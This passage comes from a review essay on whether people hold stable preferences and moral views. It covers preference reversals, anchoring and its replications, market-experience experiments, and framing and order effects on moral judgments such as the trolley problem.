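where *k*, the weight of the winnings, can be larger for prices than for choices. Take a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and an 11/36 chance of winning $16. The safer bet scores higher if *k* is below about 0.83, and the long shot scores higher if it is above. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone's *k* is 0.7 in choices and 0.95 in prices. In choices, the safer bet is as good as $3.84 in cash and the long shot is as good as $2.94. Their prices are $3.88 and $4.59. The change in weight raises the long shot by more than half and barely moves the safer bet, which is the pattern that the diagnosis found. When the experimenters estimated the two weights separately for each of 179 people, the winnings counted for more in prices than in choices for 87 percent of them.

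If this explanation is right, reversals should become less common when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, gave 248 students three pairs of bets with cash prizes and three with prizes such as cinema passes, dinners and holidays. Reversals fell from 41 percent with cash prizes to 24 percent with the others. The students chose the safer bet about equally often for both kinds of prize (63 and 66 percent of the time), so the drop came from the prices they put on the bets. They priced the safer bet higher 33 percent of the time when the prizes were cash and 54 percent of the time when they weren't. The two sets of bets also had different odds, so the prizes may not account for the whole drop. Some reversals could remain even if the explanation is right, since people can work out roughly what a dinner costs.

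Reversals also occur without risk. In another of their experiments, students chose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time but priced it higher only 25 percent of the time. When another group rated the payments from 0 to 20 instead of pricing them, the ratings agreed with the choices and reversals fell from 52 to 11 percent. Rating and pricing both involve judging one payment at a time, so judging options singly rather than together cannot have been the main cause of these reversals.

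### The most important attribute

Compatibility alone does not explain the results of experiments that Slovic published in 1975. People first filled in a missing number to make two options equally good, for example two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. When they later chose between the matched options, they should have been indifferent, but they tended to choose whichever was better on the attribute they considered more important.

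Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, called this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute has more weight in choosing than in matching. One problem compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67 percent took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. For example, the more effective programme cost $55 million in the original problem, so anyone who filled in a lower cost for it must have considered it too expensive at $55 million. Judged by these answers, only 4 percent preferred the programme that saved more lives.

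A likely reason is that choosing allows a simple rule, such as "take the one that saves more lives", which is easy to apply and defend, whereas matching requires people to decide how much money a life is worth. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same contrast more generally between qualitative and quantitative tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the main attribute more often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred it than when they matched options or put a monetary value on them. Ratings fell in between.

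Both effects seem to influence how people evaluate bets. Slovic and colleagues had 200 students evaluate 12 pairs of bets by choosing between them, pricing them, and filling in either a missing probability or a missing payoff.

| Method | Answers favouring the safer bet |
|---|---|
| Choosing between the bets | 76% |
| Filling in a missing probability | 73% |
| Filling in a missing payoff | 49% |
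| Pricing each bet | 37% |

Compatibility explains the gap between the two middle rows, because people gave more weight to whichever quantity they had to fill in. If compatibility were the only effect, choices should have fallen between those two rows, since a choice is expressed neither as a probability nor as money, but they came out at the top. Slovic and colleagues concluded that probability must be the more prominent attribute of a bet, which would give it extra weight in choices. They adopted this explanation only after seeing the results, which they had not expected, though earlier studies had shown that probability also dominates ratings of bets.

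The gap between choosing and pricing also depended on the size of the payoffs. Half of the pairs had payoffs 25 times as large as those in the other half. With the larger payoffs, the gap fell from 42 points to 24, mainly because prices moved towards the safer bet. Neither effect obviously predicts this.

### What follows about values

By 1995 Slovic had concluded that people often construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". They may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most important attribute, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for a decisive reason. The claim applies to preferences among important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, not to all preferences. Tversky likewise said that perhaps the main observation calling for a constructive approach is that choices depend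 on how preferences are elicited.

This conclusion goes beyond what the experiments show. Preference reversals refute the view that people have a single order of preference that every method measures accurately, apart from random error. But the stable-value model can also fit reversals, because it allows each method to shift people's answers in its own way. In the example above, the true values could be $3.84 and $2.94, with the price question inflating the second. They could also be the two prices, with the choice question making the long shot seem worse than it is.

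Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves once read the evidence this way. In their casino report they wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information may lead people to use strategies that "do an injustice" to their underlying values, which assumes that people have such values. By 1995 researchers had found reversals with many more kinds of options and methods and had explained them better, but the basic finding was the same. An explanation of how a method changes the weights fits a distorted value as well as a constructed one.

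Compatibility also affects judgments that have a right answer. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 students the 1986 market value of twelve large companies and their rank by profit in 1987. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by 1987 market value. The two groups should have put the companies in the same order. But when one company had the higher 1986 value and the other had the better profit rank, the dollar group put the company with the higher 1986 value ahead 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the rank group. For instance, the rank group correctly put Dow Chemical, which was worth slightly more, ahead of Chevron, and the dollar group reversed them.

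So people's answers can depend on the method even when the question has a correct answer. The students may still have constructed their beliefs about Dow Chemical's market value when asked, which is how Slovic and colleagues interpreted the result. But the comparison with preferences is limited, because researchers can look up the market value, while a stable preference would have to exist inside the person and they have no record of it against which to check the choice or the price.

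There is also a position between the two. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) point out that prices and choices should agree if prices reflect preferences and people combine the value of the money and the odds by the same rule in both tasks. People could therefore have stable feelings about money and risk but combine them differently depending on the question. One of the students in the 1971 interviews described something similar, saying that he used two different models for the two tasks and saw no reason to change them. Such a person has no stable value for the bet as a whole, unless one of the rules is the right one.

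The road safety problem makes it hard to assume that choosing is the right method, even though people make choices more often than they state selling prices. If people have a stable view of how much to spend on saving a life, then choosing or matching must give the wrong measure of it for most of them. It isn't clear that choosing by a quick rule about saving more lives comes closer to their considered view than explicitly comparing lives and money.

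The method of asking matters when governments survey people about what they would pay to protect the environment. Slovic describes an experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a monetary value on each. In 41 percent of cases they chose the cleaner air but valued the computer more highly. In response, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that survey designers should see themselves as architects, not archaeologists, and help respondents build a defensible value by considering each aspect separately and then combining the results. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result still depends on the method, because someone has to ask how much each aspect counts, and in the road safety problem the answer depended on whether people chose or matched.

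## 1986 to 2026: Whether experience and clear instructions reveal a settled preference

Most people in the experiments on preference reversals had little practice at pricing bets, so their first answers may be poor evidence of what they wanted. The economist Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to discredit the reversals, took this possibility seriously. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986), he argued that laboratory markets often behave much as economic theory predicts, even though individuals often don't. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he used the discovered preference hypothesis to try to reconcile the behavior of markets with that of individuals.

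According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. Plott wrote that attitudes such as risk aversion are "discovered as are other elements of the environment". At first, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, and their choices may be inconsistent. With practice, feedback and real consequences, they choose more carefully and consistently. Eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing carefully, which matters in a market or a committee.

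In terms of the stable-value model, practice shrinks both the random error and the frame shift. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much practice people need, so its defenders can always attribute a lasting inconsistency to too little practice.

### Do markets uncover preferences or shape them?

The best early evidence for Plott's view came from experiments that largely eliminated preference reversals. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), when participants reversed their preferences, Chu and Chu put them through a money pump and kept the profit. The reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds.

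In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) used repeated auctions. In one type, the winning bidder trades at the next-best bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Reversals were common in the first round, but after five rounds with feedback and real money, the usual pattern had disappeared.

Neither result shows that participants had discovered a preference they already had. Someone who loses money through a reversal can stop the losses by changing either their choice or their prices. The penalty is the same whichever answer was closer to their true preference, so they can learn from it to be consistent, but not which answer to keep.

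Auctions also show people what others are willing to pay. In Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), the rival to Plott's explanation is called the shaping hypothesis: people adjust their preferences in response to market prices. A simple version is

$$y_{n+1} = y_n + a\,(p_n - y_n)$$

where *y* is a person's valuation in round *n*, *p* is the market price in that round, and *a* is how far the person moves towards it. If the price stays the same and people move 30 percent of the way each time, five rounds will close about five-sixths of the gap. Their valuations will settle down and look consistent even if they had no preference to discover. The two hypotheses differ over where valuations settle. On Plott's view, each person should settle at their own value whatever the market price, whereas on the shaping view a different price should lead them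 to a different valuation.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* by manipulating the prices people expected. They separated the influence of price cues from that of market discipline, the way a market penalises mistakes and so encourages people to correct them. The manipulation systematically changed both individual valuations and the prices that emerged, which supports the view that markets shape preferences. Cox and Grether's participants had also adjusted their bids towards the market price. They were bidding on bets whose odds and prizes they already knew, so it is hard to see what they could have learned from the price about their own preferences.

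Repeated markets don't remove every inconsistency either. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, controlled for factors that earlier experiments had neglected. With repetition, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up shrank, but preference reversals did not decline.

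*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with Plott's hypothesis. Moderate market experience removed the usual reversal, but with more experience people began to make the opposite one, choosing the long shot while pricing the safer bet higher. If they had discovered a stable preference after a few rounds, they would have had no reason to start contradicting it in the other direction. An experimenter who stopped at the right moment would have seen consistent answers and could easily have mistaken them for settled preferences.

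Practice makes people more consistent in some tasks. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, describe the evidence as mixed and list several experiments in which choices moved towards the standards of rational choice theory. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, considered the possibility that inconsistent answers are errors in stating consistent preferences. The economic theory would then still hold. But even if Plott is right, an opinion survey that asks people once what they would pay to protect a wetland would record their errors.

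### A card worth exactly $2

People may also give inconsistent prices because they misunderstand how the experiment works. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Cason and Plott tested this by giving students a card clearly worth $2 in cash and asking each of them to name a price for selling it back. As in the Las Vegas casino, a student sold at a randomly drawn price if that price was at least as high as the one they had named. Otherwise, the student redeemed the card for $2.

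The best price to name under these rules is $2. Only 16.7 percent of the students came within 5 cents of it on the first attempt, and 31.1 percent did on a second.

Cason and Plott argued that many of the others had mistaken the task for a different one, a first-price auction, in which a successful seller receives the price they asked for. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from zero to *M*. A student who asks for *b* and makes this mistake will expect to earn, on average,

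$$2\cdot\frac{b}{M} + b\left(1-\frac{b}{M}\right)$$

This is highest when *b* is halfway between $2 and *M*. The student should ask for $4 if drawn prices go up to $6, and $5 if they go up to $8. An experimenter who didn't know that the student valued the card at $2 in both cases might conclude that the wider range had made the student value it more.

The same mistake could make sellers ask for more than an object is worth to them and buyers offer less, which would look as if owning something increased its value. The mistake explains preference reversals less convincingly. A seller who always names a price halfway between a bet's value and the top of the range will ask too much for both bets in a pair, but will still put the higher price on the bet they value more. Reversals also occurred in experiments with imaginary bets and no selling procedure.

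Later tests confirmed that people misprice the card but cast doubt on the reason. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019), which uses the pricing procedure's full name, broadly replicated the mispricing. But it found that the misunderstanding that would explain the mispricing could not also explain what people did in closely related tasks, including a real first-price auction. *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2020) reports that only 7.9 percent of participants in the replication priced the card within 5 cents of its value at the first attempt, and 13.5 percent at the second. Participants who saw the two tasks side by side treated them as the same, even though the experimenters had warned them that the tasks were different.

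Drichoutis and Nayga ran their own version with 269 students in Athens. The card was worth €5 and the drawn prices went up to €8, so a student who mistook the task for a first-price auction should have asked for €6.50. Some students had to remember one letter while they set a price, and others six. With one letter, 15 percent of offers were close to €5 and only 2 percent were close to €6.50. With six letters, 5 percent were close to €5 and 11 percent were close to €6.50.

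Random choice could explain why students under mental strain seemed to mistake one task for the other. If they had picked prices at random, about 5 percent of offers would have fallen in the band around €5 and 6.5 percent in the band around €6.50. A statistical model of the offers also suggested that students with six letters to remember were choosing almost at random, and it found no evidence that they thought they were in a first-price auction. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were largely unaffected by the strain.

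Careful instructions don't solve the problem. In a large online experiment, 2,575 people priced cards worth $1 or $3 after seeing several worked examples and answering comprehension questions. Only 15.5 percent of their prices were exactly right, and about a quarter were within 5 percent of the true value. Having a chance of being paid, rather than knowing the payoffs were imaginary, made no measurable difference. Errors were larger when the range of possible prices was wider. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026) set out a further test of this effect in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*.

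The card is one of the few cases in which we know the stable value *v*. It shows that an elicitation procedure can systematically distort answers even when everyone has the same stable value and knows what it is. A distorted answer alone therefore does not show that someone constructed a preference.

Misunderstanding can't explain all framing effects. Plott and Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared after thorough instructions and paid practice, though Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler later failed to replicate this. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015), in *Game form misconceptions are not necessary...*, tested people's understanding of the procedure by checking whether they priced an object of known value correctly and could work out their own payoffs. Among those who did both, sellers still asked for more than buyers offered.

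### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Plott's hypothesis implies that people should have little trouble valuing something simple that they have just experienced. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that even these valuations depended heavily on an irrelevant number (an anchor) that people had considered first.

In the first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to take both seriously. Students with numbers above the median were willing to pay 57 to 107 percent more than the rest, depending on the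 product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest. Each of these groups had only about 11 people, so the exact ratio between the two averages is unreliable.

Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and almost all valued the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination of arbitrary prices and sensible ordering "coherent arbitrariness".

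A student may have only a vague idea of what a keyboard is worth, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise. The noise had no market price, and people could hear it before deciding how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. In the second experiment, 132 participants listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. One group then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another group considered 50 cents, and a third saw no anchor price. All participants then stated the payment they would want for hearing the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, pricing each duration three times.

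| Experiment | Low anchor | High anchor | Average price after low anchor | Average price after high anchor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, up to 1 minute | 10¢ | 50¢ | 39.8¢ | 59.6¢ | 50% |
| Noise, up to 10 minutes | Social security number below median | Above median | $3.55 | $5.76 | 62% |
| Noise in an auction, 30 seconds | 10¢ | $1 | 38¢ | $1.32 | 247% |
| Three different noises, first price | 10¢ | 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 72.8¢ | 117% |

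In the second experiment, the group without an anchor asked for 43.9 cents on average, close to the low-anchor group's price. Prices fell a little over the nine rounds, but the groups' prices did not converge. All three groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the ratios between prices for different lengths were about the same in each group.

The auctions more directly challenge the idea that markets correct people's mistakes. Fifty-three students, in groups of six to eight, competed to be paid for listening to noises and could see all the bids after every round. Bids converged within each group, but the bids of groups with different anchors stayed apart. People in the high-anchor groups earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. Because everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, learning from one another in effect only made them more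 confident in an arbitrary price.

Participants may have thought the experimenter chose the anchor because it was a reasonable price. The ten-minute version made this less likely by using their own social security numbers as anchors. Another experiment tested the idea with three different noises, each with a new anchor. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same anchors in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three anchors, so they should have asked for similar amounts if they were treating the anchors as information. But the first anchor still mattered more than the latest one. The group that had started with 90 cents asked for 63.1 cents for the third noise, even though it had just seen the 10-cent anchor, while the group that had started with 10 cents asked for 45.3 cents.

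Ariely and colleagues concluded that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. Their first decision within this range is easy to influence, but they then try to keep later decisions consistent with it. Because they remember what they chose before, their choices can obey the rules of rational choice even if they didn't begin with a precise preference.

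Most of the orderliness seems to come from comparing one noise with another. In the ten-minute version, some people priced the shortest noise first and others the longest. Their first prices averaged $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600 seconds, only 37 percent more for a noise six times as long. People priced the same noises differently when they judged them after the other lengths. The group that had begun with the shortest noise then asked for $7.15 for 600 seconds, and the group that had begun with the longest asked for $2.01 for 100 seconds.

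A defender of stable values can still accept much of this. Suppose that each noise has a stable degree of unpleasantness *u*, and that people turn it into money by multiplying it by some number:

$$y_f = k_f\,u$$

If an anchor changes only *k*, the order of the prices and the ratios between them stay the same, as they roughly did in the second experiment. On this account, people know how unpleasant the noise is but have no settled rate for converting unpleasantness into money. In the ten-minute version, participants also ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, and the anchor had no detectable effect on its rank. But a rank among eleven items is a crude measure, and the auction results fit the equation less well. The price of a 60-second noise was 2.8 times that of a 10-second noise in the low-anchor groups and 4.5 times in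 the high-anchor groups.

Even if the equation is right, there may be no true price. If *k* has no set value before someone is asked how much they should be paid to listen, 40 cents and 60 cents are equally good answers.

### How well anchoring has held up

The size of these effects is now in doubt. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same kind of manipulation on ordinary products and simple lotteries. They found a very weak effect on products and none on lotteries.

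In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect, which chance could explain. They also showed why a single surprising result deserves caution. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 ideas tested are true, and an experiment detects a true effect 80 percent of the time and reports an effect 5 percent of the time when there is none. The 1,000 tests will then produce 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so a positive result has a 64 percent chance of being right. That chance rises to 97 percent if a second experiment of the same quality also finds the effect, and falls to 27 percent if it doesn't.

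On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn argued that this failure was misleading. Many participants in the replication had asked for very little money whatever anchor they saw, and a low anchor has little room to reduce prices already close to zero. If the replication had only a 20 percent chance of detecting a true effect, its failure would lower the probability that the effect is real only from 64 to 60 percent.

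Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, noted that anchoring reliably affects factual estimates, but that studies of what people would pay had produced inconsistent results. Combining many experiments gives a better estimate of the effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price, weaker than in the early experiments.

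The largest analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* by Schley and Weingarten, covers 2,601 estimates from research on all kinds of anchoring. Across the 1,280 comparisons of a high anchor with a low one, the average difference was 0.825 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the high anchor would give a higher answer than a random person who saw the low anchor about 72 percent of the time. The effect remained large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

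This average predicts the result of any single experiment poorly, because about 94 percent of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had a financial incentive. Both conditions held in the experiments with social security numbers, so the threefold differences in keyboard prices are probably far larger than a typical replication would find.

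On current evidence, anchors probably have a moderate effect on what people will pay or accept, and a smaller effect, possibly close to zero, when the anchor is obviously random and real money is at stake. A small effect would mean that most people have a fairly narrow range of acceptable prices for familiar things, but it would not show that they have an exact price in mind. The failed replications do not concern the orderly relation between people's first price and their later ones, which could hold even if a random number has little influence on the first price.

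### Inherent preferences and the effects of practice

Itamar Simonson took a middle position in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He thought researchers had paid so much attention to how easily preferences change that they had neglected the preferences people bring to a choice. Someone choosing between soft, medium and firm pillows from a list may construct a preference for the medium one because it is in the middle. But after a few nights, whether they find it comfortable will have little to do with the list. Simonson called such lasting dispositions inherent preferences and suggested that they can remain dormant until people encounter something that brings them out.

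On this view, people may never learn which pillow they would like by practicing choosing from lists, because they have to sleep on the pillows to find out. The view also explains how people can have real likes and dislikes even though their answers about unfamiliar options depend on the frame.

Simonson and Aner Sela looked for inherent preferences by comparing identical and fraternal twins in *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* (2011). Identical twins were more alike in how much they liked some things, such as chocolate, mustard and jazz. They were also more alike in their tendency to choose compromise options and sure gains, which suggests that people also inherit ways of responding to how a choice is presented. Such evidence can show that some lasting disposition exists, but it can't measure how much a particular person values a particular product.

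Other preferences seem to become stable because people keep acting on them. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, found that making choices stabilized people's preferences more than experience of the options alone, and that effortful choices helped too. This fits Plott's account of practice, but also the idea that people decide what they prefer and then remember the decision.

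In later experiments, arbitrary anchors had lasting effects on what people were willing to pay. People who had seen a relatively low anchor gave more stable valuations afterwards than people who had seen none. Because an irrelevant number can help make valuations stable, stability is weak evidence that a preference existed before the first question.

The frame in which people practise may also affect what they learn. In *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction* (2008), Amir and Levav had people choose repeatedly from similar sets of options. Some sets included an option that was clearly worse than one of the others, which made the better one look attractive. People who practised with these sets could choose consistently without deciding how much each attribute mattered to them. When the sets changed, their preferences were less stable than those of people whose practice had forced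 them to make trade-offs.

Experience can mislead people even when they have a fixed preference to discover. Someone who wrongly expects to dislike an unfamiliar food may never try it and so never correct the mistake, while someone who wrongly expects to like it will try it and find out. In an experiment on learning by trial and error, participants became too pessimistic about the options for this reason, and some stopped sampling before finding the ones they would have liked best.

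## 1996 to 2022: Framing, order and stability in moral judgment

People may have no exact price for a keyboard and still have firm views about right and wrong. Researchers have mostly tested whether moral views are firm with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the version called Switch, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path. Many people accept diverting the trolley, but most reject pushing the man.

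In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) varied the wording and order of moral dilemmas. People were more likely to agree with diverting a trolley when the question described the act as saving five people than when it described the same act as killing one, even though everyone knew that five would live and one would die. Order mattered in a series made up of one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two series that used different dilemmas. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that both effects were real but not always large, and that some sets of problems produced neither.

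### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral scenarios swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed two comparison groups, even though philosophers who specialise in ethics have usually thought about the trolley problem for years. Across all groups, about 70 percent of participants who read about pushing the man first rated pushing him and diverting the trolley as equally good or bad, compared with 54 percent of those who read about diverting first. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn diverting too, but people who had just accepted diverting still condemned pushing.

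This order effect could be reasonable, since reading Push first might give people a good reason to reconsider Switch. But by the end of the questionnaire everyone had read the same scenarios, so the order should no longer have affected their general principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore asked about the doctrine of double effect, the standard justification for treating Push and Switch differently. It holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

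In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first and 46 percent if they had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck, favoured the same kind of answer as the first, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Among people with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. Schwitzgebel interpreted the results to mean that many philosophers had first judged the cases under the influence of the order and then picked a principle to fit.

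The effect on principles did not replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 59 percent endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 percent after reading the other case first. Only 66 of the philosophers answered under conditions close to those of the earlier study, too few to rule out an effect of the original size.

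The effects on particular cases were much more robust. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push averaged 5.5 and 5.2. Each participant also answered two versions of the disease problem, one about a disease and the other about a nuclear accident. One version was worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. On the first of the two, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32 percent under the "saved" wording, compared with 83 and 43 percent of the other academics.

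To give expertise a better chance of reducing these effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others, but their framing and order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew about framing effects, claimed expertise in the subject or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Some of these subgroups were small, so the study could have missed modest benefits of expertise. A 15-second delay also allows far less reflection than the months a philosopher might spend on a paper.

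### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such results against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. He argued in 2008 that:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified without independent confirmation.
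2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. Framing effects occur in many of the situations in which people form moral intuitions.
4. People ought to be aware that they do.
5. In those situations, therefore, a moral intuition is justified only if the person can infer it from something else.

The argument works even if no one knows the right answer to a dilemma, because if a person would call an act wrong under one wording and permissible under another, at least one verdict is mistaken. The argument works equally well whether the frame distorts a settled moral view or the person has none.

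In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) objected to the second premise. A process can make some errors and still be reliable, as eyesight is, so reliability depends on how often the frame changes people's verdicts. Demaree-Cotton estimated this by subtracting the percentage of people who gave a verdict under one frame from the percentage who gave it under the other. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, for example, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, and then one in which he was a friend, 88 percent thought it worse to lie to the friend. In the opposite order, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton concluded that the order changed the verdict for 22 percent of people and made no difference for the other 78 percent.

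By this calculation, an average of 80 percent of verdicts would have stayed the same across 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, with a range of 60 to 96 percent. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a clearly unjustified belief had a 45 percent chance of error. Demaree-Cotton thought 80 percent was probably good enough for a judgment to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

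But subtraction gives only the smallest number of people who could have changed their verdict, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a share *a* of people approve of an act under one frame and a share *b* approve under the other, the share whose verdict depends on the frame can be anything in the range

$$|a-b| \;\le\; \text{share who change} \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b)$$

For the car sale, the range is 22 to 46 percent. If 60 percent approve under one frame and 40 percent under the other, the range is 20 to 100 percent. At the lower end, 20 percent of people approve only under the first frame and everyone else has a fixed view. At the upper end, 60 percent approve only under the first frame and the other 40 percent approve only under the second, so nobody has a fixed view.

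The share of people who change their verdict also differs from the error rate. If both frames are equally common, people who change will be wrong half of the time, so 20 percent of people changing would add errors in 10 percent of judgments. This helps Demaree-Cotton's case. But people who give the same verdict under both frames may be wrong both times, and the experiments cannot detect such errors. Outside the laboratory, people may also encounter several frames at once. If each of three frames independently had a 20 percent chance of changing a verdict, the chance that at least one would change it is about 49 percent. Demaree-Cotton acknowledged this worry, but nobody had studied how such frames combine.

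### Average ratings and verdicts

Many experiments report a shift in an average rating, which is a poor guide to how many people changed their verdict. Suppose ten people rate an act 6 on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scale, where ratings above 4 mean the act is bad. If a different frame moves all of them to 5, the average falls by one point and everyone still thinks the act is bad. If it moves two of them to 1 and leaves the rest at 6, the average also falls by one point, but a fifth of the group now thinks the act is good.

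The same caution applies to the largest summary of these experiments. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost. When different people saw the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split overall, this is a gap of about 20 percentage points between the frames.

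The true figure is probably lower. The published literature contained few small experiments with small effects, which suggests that many went unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to make up for the missing ones, the estimate fell to 0.22, or a gap of roughly 10 points. This correction depends on a guess about what the missing experiments found, so it is better to treat the two figures as a range.

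McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, thought the results of their 2021 analysis made moral intuitions look less reliable than Demaree-Cotton had suggested. But the two reviews cover largely different evidence. About 85 percent of the estimates in the 2021 analysis came from the disease problem or modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded the original disease problem because it asks which programme people favour, not whether choosing it would be right or wrong. The pooled effect therefore describes responses to the disease problem well, but it is a poor guide to everyday judgments about lying or breaking a promise.

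### What one person would say twice

McDonald and colleagues also objected that Demaree-Cotton's subtraction misuses experiments in which each person sees only one frame. Such experiments, including the original disease-problem experiment, cannot show that any one person holds two conflicting views.

Even asking the same people under both frames doesn't show how much a frame matters to individuals, because some people change their answer when the frame stays the same. An experimenter also has to know how often that happens. Suppose everyone approves of an act with a probability of 60 percent under one frame and 40 percent under the other, and each answer is independent of the last. Then 52 percent of people will give conflicting answers under the two frames. But 48 percent will give conflicting answers if asked twice under the same frame, so the change of frame accounts for very little of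 the inconsistency.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people under different frames, using four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then measured how often people change their answer under the same frame. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), they asked 288 people in Britain and the United States to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, then judge them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed. They rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), with 4 meaning neither.

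| Dilemma | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% |
| Footbridge (the Push case) | 48% | 10% |
| Baby | 51% | 12% |
| Shark | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 56% | 20% |
| Average | 49% | 14% |

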